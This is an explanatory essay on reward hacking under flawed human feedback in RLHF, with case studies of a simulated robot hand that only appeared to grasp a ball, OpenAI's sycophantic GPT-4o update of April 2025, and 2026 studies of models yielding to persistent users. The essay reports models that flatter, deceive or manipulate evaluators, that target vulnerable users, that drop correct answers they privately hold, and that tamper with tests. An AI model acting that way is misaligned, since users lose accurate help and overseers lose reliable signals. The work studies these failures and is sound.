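# Reward hacking under imperfect human feedback, and whether learned priors can correct the errors

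## Training on human approval and the two kinds of rating error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for goals they cannot write as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a fair summary, where people can still tell a better result from a worse one. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), still under revision in November 2026, describes RLHF as one part of a longer training process. In other parts, the model learns to imitate example answers or is rewarded for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths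 problem.

RLHF trains on human approval, which is an imperfect guide to quality. If people tend to prefer a confident answer to a correct one, a system that learns to sound more confident will score higher without becoming more useful. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the training score without producing the result it stands for. There are several proposals for correcting the errors in human judgement, and each depends on assumptions about those errors.

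### From comparisons to a trained policy

The process starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, this model is called the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible response. Developers sample two responses to the same prompt, and an evaluator, usually a paid worker but increasingly another language model, marks the better one. Comparisons are the usual format because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one. For InstructGPT, its 2022 model, OpenAI trained on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. Lambert points out that the winning answer may still be wrong, only less so than the other.

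The second step fits a reward model, usually a language model altered to put out a single number r(y) for a response y. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these scores to the choices:

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

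In the third step the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average score. There is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With π for the policy under training and π₀ for the starting policy, the objective is:

maximise (average of r(y) over responses from π) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over responses produced by the new policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the new policy often produces responses that the old one would almost never have produced. If the old policy gave two answers equal probability and the new one gives the first a probability of 90%,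 the divergence is about 0.37.

The number λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives the exact form of the best possible policy for this objective: multiply each response's starting probability by e^(r(y)/λ), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. If two responses start equally likely and one scores a point higher, the odds in its favour become 2.7 to 1 when λ is 1, and about 22,000 to 1 when λ is 0.1. A small λ therefore means strong optimisation pressure towards high scores and away from the starting point. With enough of this pressure, the score can keep rising while quality falls.

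Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, the best-known way to do this, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It also relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, so errors in the comparisons still affect the policy.

### Two gaps between score and value

Let u(y) be how good a response really is for the people it should serve. Let h(y) be the score that would reproduce the evaluators' judgements exactly. The error in the reward model then splits in two:

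r(y) − u(y) = [r(y) − h(y)] + [h(y) − u(y)]

The first bracket is the gap between the reward model's scores and human judgements, and the second is the gap between those judgements and what people want. Suppose a fluent but false answer is worth 2 points, evaluators would give it 6, and the reward model gives it 7. A reward model that predicted the evaluators' ratings perfectly would remove one point of the error and leave the other four.

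The first gap, between the reward model and the evaluators' judgments, arises because the comparisons are finite, the model fits them imperfectly, and training moves the policy towards responses unlike any that the evaluators compared. Developers can narrow it by collecting more comparisons, using a larger reward model, and collecting fresh comparisons on the current policy's output. These measures make the reward model imitate the evaluators more closely, including their mistakes.

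In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) attribute the second gap to reward models learning human approval rather than human benefit. They cite a 2022 experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Lambert lists several biases found in comparison data. Evaluators favour longer answers and certain formatting, give too much weight to an answer's opening words, and prefer answers that agree with them. This last preference is the root of sycophancy, in which a model endorses the user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy, and training can amplify it.

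The usual check on a reward model cannot detect errors that the human evaluators make consistently. Developers hold back some comparisons from training and count how many the model predicts correctly. The same evaluators made those comparisons, so a model that had learned their consistent errors would still score highly.

A more radical doubt is whether people have settled preferences for their judgements to misreport. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people often answer questions on which they hold no opinion, building a judgement on the spot from whatever the question makes salient. For such questions u may not exist, and training harder on the answers only fits the model more closely to measurement error. The argument has much more force for matters of taste than for factual errors in a summary, which an evaluator can judge correctly or incorrectly. Most of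 the experiments on correcting feedback use tasks that, like spotting factual errors, have a right answer.

### Why some errors cancel and others do not

Suppose a plain correct answer is worth 6 points and a confident wrong one is worth 5. If each evaluator's rating is independently and equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 points too low, the error is random, and averaging reduces it. The average of 4 ratings will typically be off by 1 point, the average of 100 by 0.2, and the average of 10,000 by 0.02. With enough ratings, the correct answer gets the higher average rating.

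Suppose that every evaluator also rates the confident wrong answer 1.5 points too high. This is systematic error, a mistake that follows a pattern. The averages now settle at 6 for the correct answer and 6.5 for the wrong one. With only 4 ratings each, the correct answer still comes out ahead by chance about 36% of the time. With 100 ratings that falls to about 4%, and with 10,000 it practically never happens, so more data makes the wrong ranking more certain. Because the error follows a pattern, a reward model can learn to predict it and a policy can learn to produce whatever triggers it.

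The same thing happens with comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a case in which evaluators under sustained stress come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Suppose a fifth of the comparisons come from people in that state, and the state raises the chance of choosing such an answer by 15 percentage points. If the choice would otherwise be even, the overall chance of choosing that answer rises from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fits the data exactly gives the answer a lead of about 0.12 points. With λ at 0.1, this small lead multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by 3.3. The numbers are illustrative, and the stress effect is a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured in RLHF data.

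In their example, evaluators who share working conditions may make correlated mistakes, so their random errors cancel more slowly. If 1,000 evaluators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Hiring more groups would fix that, but it wouldn't change the move from 0.50 to 0.53, which is the same size whether or not the evaluators are independent.

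Agreement between evaluators also does not show that they are right. Casper and colleagues report agreement rates from 63% to 77% in three well-known RLHF projects, counting agreement among evaluators and between evaluators and researchers. If mistakes were independent and equally likely in either direction, two evaluators who agreed that often would each be right about 75% to 87% of the time. But two evaluators who pick the longer answer nine times in ten, regardless of its quality, agree with each other 82% of the time, so a quality check based on agreement would rank them above the first pair.

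A popular defence against reward hacking is to train several reward models and average their scores. How much this helps depends on how correlated the models' errors are. If J models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged error is 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J times that of a single model. Ten models with a correlation of 0.3 reduce it to 37%, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 30%. Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues (2023) found this kind of limit in practice in *Helping or Herding?*. Their ensembles outperformed single reward models, most clearly when the members were pretrained separately, but some forms of reward hacking persisted because all the members had similar error patterns. Reward hacking also occurred in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), where a policy was trained on school maths problems with a group of language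 models as evaluators. The policy improved at first, but late in training its reward from the group kept rising while the accuracy of its answers fell.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that if reward models' errors are unbiased, training on the average of their rewards approaches the result of training on the true reward as more models are added. If the errors share a bias, training approaches the policy that best fits the biased average. Reward models trained on the same evaluators' choices more or less inevitably share those evaluators' systematic errors, so averaging reduces the models' individual errors but not the ones they learned from the evaluators.

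Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that an error shared by all the reward models cannot be identified from their scores alone, however many scores are collected. If every model gives long answers two points too many, the scores are the same as if long answers really were two points better and no model had erred. Telling the two situations apart requires information from outside the scores, such as a program that checks the answer, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

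### Bayes' rule and what a correction has to assume

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, and it shows where that outside information enters. A learner that wants to know which of two answers is better needs two things before the evaluator's choice can tell it anything. One is a prior, what the learner holds probable before it sees the feedback. The other is a feedback-error model, a statement of how likely each judgement is, given what is actually good. (In textbooks on Bayes' rule this second part is called the likelihood.) For answers A and B, when the evaluator picks B:

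odds that A is better, after the judgement = odds before × P(picks B if A is better) / P(picks B if B is better)

Suppose the learner starts out 90% sure that A is better, which is odds of 9 to 1. The evaluator picks B. What the learner should now believe depends on the feedback-error model:

| Assumed evaluator | P(picks B if A is better) | P(picks B if B is better) | Probability that A is better, afterwards |
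|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time, in either direction | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Right 95% of the time, in either direction | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Picks B 90% of the time, whichever is better | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A learner that assumes the second row when the first is true will drop a belief it should have kept. In the third row, the judgement carries no information, so the learner should ignore it.

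A wrong model of feedback errors does much more harm when judgements are repeated. Suppose ten evaluators of the third kind judge the pair and nine pick B, as expected. A learner that treats them as independent evaluators who are right 70% of the time goes from 90% sure of A to 1% sure, even though the ten judgements contained no information about which option is better.

Ordinary RLHF also has a model of feedback error, the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that evaluators err at random and mostly between answers of nearly equal quality. A common extension, which Liu and colleagues describe, multiplies the score difference by a reliability number β for each evaluator. An evaluator with β = 0 picks at random, and one with a high β almost always picks the better answer. No positive β describes someone who regularly picks the worse answer because it is longer. The reward model can fit such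 choices only by giving length a higher score, so the policy learns to pursue length as well as quality.

Casper and colleagues note that training with a KL penalty in the objective can be read as Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior. This prior describes which responses a language model is likely to write. It contains no information about whether an evaluator judged them correctly, and the calculation treats the reward model's score as accurate.

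Proposed corrections replace the feedback-error model, the prior, or both. Some try to infer the error model from people's behaviour, or from what the evaluator believed when judging. Others supply a better prior, such as the knowledge a language model gained in pretraining. A meta-learned prior comes from training on many related tasks instead of from a designer's explicit assumptions. The designer then doesn't have to describe human error by hand, but the method depends on the new task resembling the old ones.

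A correction can also go too far. If B is the better answer, a learner that wrongly places its evaluators in the third row of the table will still assign a 90% probability to A being better, however many of them object. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that adjusting for evaluators' biases produced better reward models, even when those biases were detected imperfectly. It also warns of paternalism when a language model overrides people's explicit feedback in deciding what is true.

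## The robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The only measure of success was people's judgements of short video clips. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reported this failure alongside the method's successes, and the failure has become a standard example of reward hacking.

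### What the camera left out

Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out the method, an early form of RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The policy starts by acting at random. From time to time, an evaluator watches two clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The system fits a reward model, which DeepMind (2017) called a "reward predictor", to these choices, then trains the policy to score well on it. The cycle repeats, and the system selects for comparison the pairs of clips whose ranking is most uncertain.

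A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took an evaluator less than an hour, while the policy built up about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick by hand, and the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly. With so little feedback, however, the policy tries many movements that no evaluator ever sees.

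In the grasping task, evaluators had to judge depth from a flat picture. From one camera, a hand around the ball can look almost the same as a hand some way in front of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators prefer a real grasp to an obvious miss 95% of the time, prefer the hand in front of the ball to an obvious miss just as often, and split evenly between the real grasp and the false one. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives both the same score, about 2.9 points above the miss. The reward doesn't favour the real grasp, and the false one is probably easier to find by chance, since it doesn't require closing the fingers around the ball.

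So the reward model could separate clips in which the hand seemed to have reached the ball from clips in which it plainly had not. It could not learn to score a real grasp above an apparent one, because the evaluators' choices did not contain that preference. Giving the model the hand's exact position in three dimensions would have let it tell the two apart, but no comparisons would have trained it to score them differently. More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped either. The fault was in the second of the two gaps between score and value, the one between the evaluators' judgements and what people want, so even a perfect predictor of those judgements would have scored the false grasp as highly as a real one.

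OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which let evaluators estimate depth and improved their judgements. Another remedy is to leave the video unchanged and model what the evaluator believed the hand was doing. But before the researchers could fix the problem, somebody had to notice that the hand was not holding the ball. Such an error is easy to notice in a simulation and much harder to notice in output such as legal advice.

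### The argument from predictable errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the general case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. His point 20 concerns human feedback. With some help from point 18, on why a reward signal is not a reliable guide to what people want, it comes to four steps:

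1. People who judge AI outputs make systematic errors, which Yudkowsky calls "regular, compactly describable, predictable".
2. The model that best predicts their judgements therefore predicts the errors too, and gives higher scores to outputs that cause them.
3. A system that maximises those scores will produce outputs that cause errors wherever these score better than good work.
4. A powerful enough system has many ways of causing errors, including deceiving or replacing the people who give the scores, so a system that maximised them perfectly would be lethal.

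Researchers have found biases towards length, formatting and agreement in comparison data, which supports the first step. The second follows from ordinary statistics, and a small calculation shows why it matters that the errors can be described briefly. Suppose that a long list of citations leads evaluators to pick the worse answer 80% of the time. A reward model that has learned this pattern will predict their choices better than one that gives the better answer an 80% chance of being picked. The advantage is 1.2 bits per comparison. If 200 comparisons out of 10,000 involve long lists of citations, the total is 240 bits, or about 30 characters of plain text. A learner that selects the shortest full description of its data will include the error if describing it takes less than that. With ten times as many comparisons, the limit is ten times as high, so a learner with more data can pick up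 subtler errors.

People disagree about the third and fourth steps. Yudkowsky states his conclusion only for systems that "perfectly learn and perfectly maximize" what the evaluators reward. Real systems do neither, and it is fair to ask how much of the conclusion holds when they learn and maximise only fairly well.

In a 2015 essay, *Two Kinds of Generalization*, Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, imagined two systems that learn from human labels how to label videos. One predicts which label a person would give. The other learns how a description such as "apple" relates to what a video shows, roughly as a person's brain does. The two agree on ordinary videos but differ on a video that contains only the text "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple". The first system may answer "apple", because a person might take the money, while the second will find only text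 and no apple. A powerful search for the video that the first system is most certain to label "apple" would turn up bribes and threats.

Training could produce either one, and Christiano thought the outcome depends on the kind of simplicity the learning process favours. A search for short programs tends to find the predictor of people, while a search for small circuits tends to find the system that judges for itself. One explanation is that a short program can run long enough to simulate a person in detail, whereas a small circuit can do only a little computation.

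He returned to the contrast in a later post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Developers train an AI both to do a task and to answer questions, using only questions that people can answer reliably. They hope it will learn to report what it knows. It might instead learn to predict what a person would answer, which fits the training data equally well but fails on questions that people could not have answered. Christiano gives two reasons to worry that the AI will learn to predict people. If the training answers contain predictable errors, predicting people fits them better than answering honestly does. And an AI that already has to predict people for its main task can reuse that ability, whereas answering honestly may require a new ability to put what it knows into words. Cleaning the data weakens only the first reason. Christiano reported that many machine-learning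 researchers expected the AI to learn to answer honestly. He tried to design a training method that avoided both problems, but did not think he had succeeded.

The robot hand's reward model only had to link certain views of the hand with approval. It did not have to represent a person with mistaken beliefs, because a learner can reproduce a human error without representing it as an error.

### Networks that tolerate wrong labels

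*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, presents the dispute between Doomimir, a pessimist whose position is close to Yudkowsky's, and Simplicia, an optimist. Simplicia grants that the argument from errors in human ratings sounds plausible as philosophy, but she has trouble reconciling it with experiments in which neural networks learn well from labels that are mostly wrong. If biased ratings behave like those labels, they should reduce performance only slightly.

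In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Random labels are right one time in ten, so for a typical image of a 3, about 11 labels in every 101 said "3" and 10 said "7", with 10 for each of the other wrong digits. The best network still classified 91% of new digits correctly. Networks needed more correct, or "clean", labels as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

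Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors with a pattern. They kept 20 noisy labels for each clean one but made some wrong digits more common than others. Accuracy held up as long as the right label was at least slightly more common than the most common wrong one, and it dropped once the two were about equally common.

That condition is the weak point in Simplicia's objection. When most evaluators prefer the confident wrong answer, the most common label is wrong, and a network that learns it learns the mistake. The errors in the experiment also depended only on which digit an image showed, not on the particular image, so a network could not learn that, for example, slanted digits are mislabeled more often. Human evaluators' errors do depend on features like length, tone, or camera position.

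A classifier's test score is also an average over typical images, whereas training a policy selects responses because they score highly. Suppose a reward model is accurate on 999 responses in 1,000 but badly overrates the remaining one. It would look excellent as a classifier. Best-of-n sampling, a simple form of optimisation, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With 10 responses, the chance of drawing an overrated one is about 1%. With 1,000 it is 63%, and the overrated response will usually be the one kept. Rolnick and colleagues assumed that their wrong labels came from a random process, not an adversary, and noted that networks are very brittle against adversarial patterns. Training a policy affects the reward model in much the same way as an adversary would, because it keeps whatever scores well.

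The digits result is still relevant, because it shows that a large share of wrong judgements need not ruin what a network learns. But the optimists' case gets better support from a closer test, in which strong students learn from flawed teachers and often outperform them.

### Staying close to human text

Simplicia's second defence is that a language model gets most of its abilities from predicting human text, and RLHF with a KL penalty adjusts it only slightly. Liu and colleagues describe the penalty as a safeguard for cases where the reward model is noisy or misspecified. Threatening an evaluator, for example, would be far from the model's usual output. A robot policy trained from scratch has no pretrained model to stay close to, so on this view the robot hand is a poor guide to language models.

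The penalty gives less protection against bad behaviour that was common to begin with. At the best policy for a given penalty strength λ, a score advantage multiplies a response's starting odds by e^(advantage/λ). Suppose flattery and bribery each earn an undeserved advantage of 2 points, and the starting model produces flattery in 10% of its responses and bribery in one in a million. With λ at 1, flattery rises to 45% of responses, while bribery rises to only about 7 in a million. With λ at 0.1, the odds multiply by almost 500 million, and either behaviour would appear in almost every response. Flattery, bluffing and invented references are all common in human writing, so staying close to human writing does not exclude them.

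Experiments on over-optimisation, the point at which a rising training score stops bringing better results, show the benefits and limits of the KL penalty. In an early example, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise text. They collected their data carefully, hiring a few contractors at a flat rate instead of using crowd workers. When they weakened the KL penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people preferred the summaries only while the policy stayed fairly close to its starting point, and liked them less as it moved further away. The most heavily optimised summaries contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

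Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, turned the curve into a formula. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so a fixed "gold" reward model played the part of the evaluators and supplied the labels for smaller proxy models. They then optimised against the proxies and measured the gold score. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the improvement in the gold score follows

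improvement = d(α − βd)

where α describes how fast optimisation pays off at first and β how fast it goes wrong. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the improvement peaks at 1 point when the divergence is 4, and has vanished by the time it reaches 16. The values of α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, but the researchers found no equally clean rule for the amount of data.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M, where K is the KL divergence allowed and M is the number of comparisons. In their experiment, a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters compared answers to 1,000 prompts, and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 of its judgements. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of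 the variation in the results. It implies that developers should increase the KL allowance with the logarithm of the amount of data, since a smaller allowance wastes information in the comparisons and a larger one invites over-optimisation. If data is the limiting factor, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the achievable improvement by only about 9%.

The square root of K comes from a short proof. Aouad and colleagues assume that the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the starting policy picks among them without regard to quality. A standard inequality from information theory then limits the average improvement to at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Minimizing this bound over t gives a ceiling of σ√(2K).

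The same inequality applies to the evaluators' errors, which gives the KL defence some mathematical support. If the errors across the starting policy's responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, then a policy within a divergence of 2 can raise the average error by at most 2 points, and a policy within a divergence of 8 by at most 4. A KL limit therefore caps both exploitation and real improvement in the same way.

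The guarantee fails if a few responses are wildly overrated. If evaluators overrate one response in 1,000 by 50 points, raising the share of such responses from 0.1% to 10% requires a KL divergence of only 0.37 and adds about 5 points to the average error. Whether the KL defence works therefore depends on how bad the worst errors are, and ratings of typical responses contain almost no information about that.

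All three studies also judged quality by the same kind of source that supplied the feedback, which was human judgement in 2020 and the gold model afterwards. The inverted U therefore reflects the first of the two gaps, a reward model's failure to match its evaluators, while the evaluators' own errors count as quality. If Stiennon and colleagues had stopped training at the top of their curve, they would have had the summaries people liked best, including any that people liked for bad reasons. The robot hand would have produced no downturn as long as the people checking it watched through the same camera.

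### Habits, plans and more capable models

Doomimir expects training to produce a system that uses its understanding of people to get the thumbs-up button pressed. Simplicia answers that this assumes the system was an agent with its own goals from the start. A language model does not use a model of human behaviour to pursue some further goal. Its training in RLHF is usually model-free, meaning that the system produces responses and the training algorithm makes the ones that scored well more likely. This procedure does not require the system to represent the reward or plan for it.

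Yudkowsky would accept part of this. Point 16 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* holds that training hard on an exact objective does not by itself create a system that pursues it. Point 20 adds that even if it did, the objective would be the wrong one. The reply therefore applies to the fourth step of the argument, the one about lethality, and barely affects the first three. The hand's policy misled its evaluators without any plan to deceive them, since it only turned camera images or joint positions into movements.

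Model-free training affects which errors a policy is likely to exploit, because it can't reinforce a behaviour the policy never tries, however well that behaviour would score. In 100,000 training responses, a habit that appears once in 100 will turn up about 1,000 times, while a trick with a one-in-a-million chance per response has about a 10% chance of appearing at all. This is the best reason to expect flattery and overconfidence from current methods before threats and bribes. It gets weaker as models become able to reason about how they are scored, since they can then work out a trick instead of finding it by luck. Doomimir similarly predicts that any system capable of powerful thinking will rely on general-purpose search, which can be aimed at almost any goal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be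 acting mainly to learn how it was scored.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory around the idea that more capable models exploit scoring errors more. A reward score has fewer dimensions than the human goals it represents, so many different behaviours receive the same score, and an honest proof may earn no more than a fabricated one. Strong optimisation finds whichever of these behaviours takes the least effort. The policy and evaluator then adapt to each other in ways that often preserve their shared blind spots. The paper lists the resulting behaviours in the order they appear as models grow more capable, from exploiting surface features such as length, through fabricating reasoning and manipulating the evaluator, to tampering with the tests or sensors that oversight relies on.

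The robot hand doesn't fit this ladder well. The survey puts tricks with camera angles on the top rung, but a small policy from 2017 managed one with no language and no knowledge of people. The level a system reaches seems to depend at least as much on what its task lets it affect as on how clever it is. A robot hand can move in front of a camera and a coding agent can rewrite its tests, but a model that only writes summaries can do neither.

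Direct measurements are scarcer than theories. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started from a better position and gained less from optimisation. Contrary to their expectation, it did not over-optimise faster. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. But both were small models from 2022 that could not reason at length about an evaluator, so the result is weak evidence about the systems of 2026. The survey's theory is no substitute for repeating the measurement on those systems.

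Capability also affects whether anyone notices a failure in time to correct it. Simplicia mentions a video-game policy that learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand edge. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training games fixed this, a repair much like the white lines. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted that failure. Predicting it hardly matters with a coin or a ball, since anyone who looks can see what went wrong and train again. But evaluators who have no time to check references will reward answers full of convincing citations whether or not the sources exist. Since the score rises and the evaluators are satisfied, no one has a reason to correct the training.

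## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and how training amplifies a taste for agreement

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and by the end of that weekend the company was trying to undo it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and the users who tried it before release had liked it.

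### What changed in training, and what the tests missed

OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), was fuller and described the training.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

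This can happen without any signal getting worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering reply, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal gets 25% of the weight, the correction still leads by 0.25 points. At 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points, and training starts to favor it.

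OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish the weights or say how much each change contributed, so the thumbs signal is the main suspected cause but has not been proven to be responsible.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, has in-house experts try the model by hand, and gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The April update did well in the automated tests and the A/B test, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

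The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it compared versions by thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage, the same kind of evidence that had probably helped to cause the problem. A model that has learned in training to earn thumbs-ups will also earn more of them in a test. Only the experts, who judged by something other than users' approval, noticed anything.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in how people were using the model. Late that night, as a stopgap, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

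OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an opt-in trial phase for some updates, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said that training would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and steer models directly away from sycophancy. Most of these measures catch a sycophantic model after training and don't settle how to interpret a thumbs-up from a user who was told what they wanted to hear.

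Williams and colleagues had simulated this kind of training half a year earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used reinforcement learning to train language models in everyday settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings, while other language models played the users and rated the responses. The trained models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

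That kind of targeting is hard to see in an average. Suppose an honest policy gets a thumbs-up 60% of the time, and manipulation raises this to 90% among the 2% of users who are vulnerable but lowers it to 20% among the rest. A policy that manipulates everyone would get about 21% and fail an A/B test. A policy that manipulates only the vulnerable users would get 60.6%, so the test would slightly favour it over the honest one. OpenAI reported no such targeting in GPT-4o, and results from simulated users may not hold for real people. Researchers also dispute whether ordinary RLHF, with paid evaluators, teaches models to mislead.

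### Agreement in the models of 2026

Newer models still give way to a user who keeps arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn and mistaken user for up to 25 turns. Each conversation opened with a question that took a false claim or a stereotype for granted. The researchers counted a collapse only when the model asserted the claim in its own voice and without conditions. The table gives the percentage of conversations that had collapsed after 5 and 25 turns, out of 100 of each kind.

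| Model | False claim, 5 turns | False claim, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

On 2% to 8% of the questions in the false-claim figures, the model never stated the right answer. On the rest, it stated the right answer and later abandoned it. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect metal, then agreed on the twelfth turn that they use weight sensors. Its written reasoning on that turn described agreeing as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the note did not appear in the reply. Among models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the correct position still appeared in that reasoning in 50% to 89% of the collapses they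 analysed. Teaching such a model more facts would not help much, because it already has the relevant fact.

Subtler cues have large effects too. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models to confirm choices such as a cat's name or a job offer, ending the question in either "right?" or "maybe?". Of these, 103 agreed more often with the "maybe?" version, by 27 points on average. Newer models are less likely to agree when a question ends in "right?". GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often with the tag than with a neutral question, while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. But when users said they had settled on an option, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average, so the models do not discount leading questions in general.

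Parikh notes that one lab documented a change in its training objective after the GPT-4o incident, but the study cannot show whether that change caused the new wariness. The study's most useful evidence on training comes from four open models whose developers published intermediate versions. None of the base versions, which had only learned to predict text, agreed noticeably more with "maybe?" than with "right?", but after post-training all four models did, by 10 to 28 points. Both options in each choice were defensible, so agreeing was not a mistake in itself, but post-training clearly changed what the models agreed with.

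Personalisation, including stored memories, can also increase sycophancy. OpenAI promised more personalisation in its first account of the incident, as part of its response, but said in its second that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measured the effect of personalisation using 3,298 messages written to draw out agreement that the facts did not support. Without personalisation, 14 models gave such agreement between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Because the profiles were synthetic and the messages were designed to elicit unsupported agreement, the rates measure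 how sensitive the models are, not how often real users get such agreement.

### How strongly evaluators favour agreement

None of this proves that a model's agreeableness comes from human feedback, since the model could also pick it up from ordinary text, where people often agree with each other. The comparison data offers more direct evidence.

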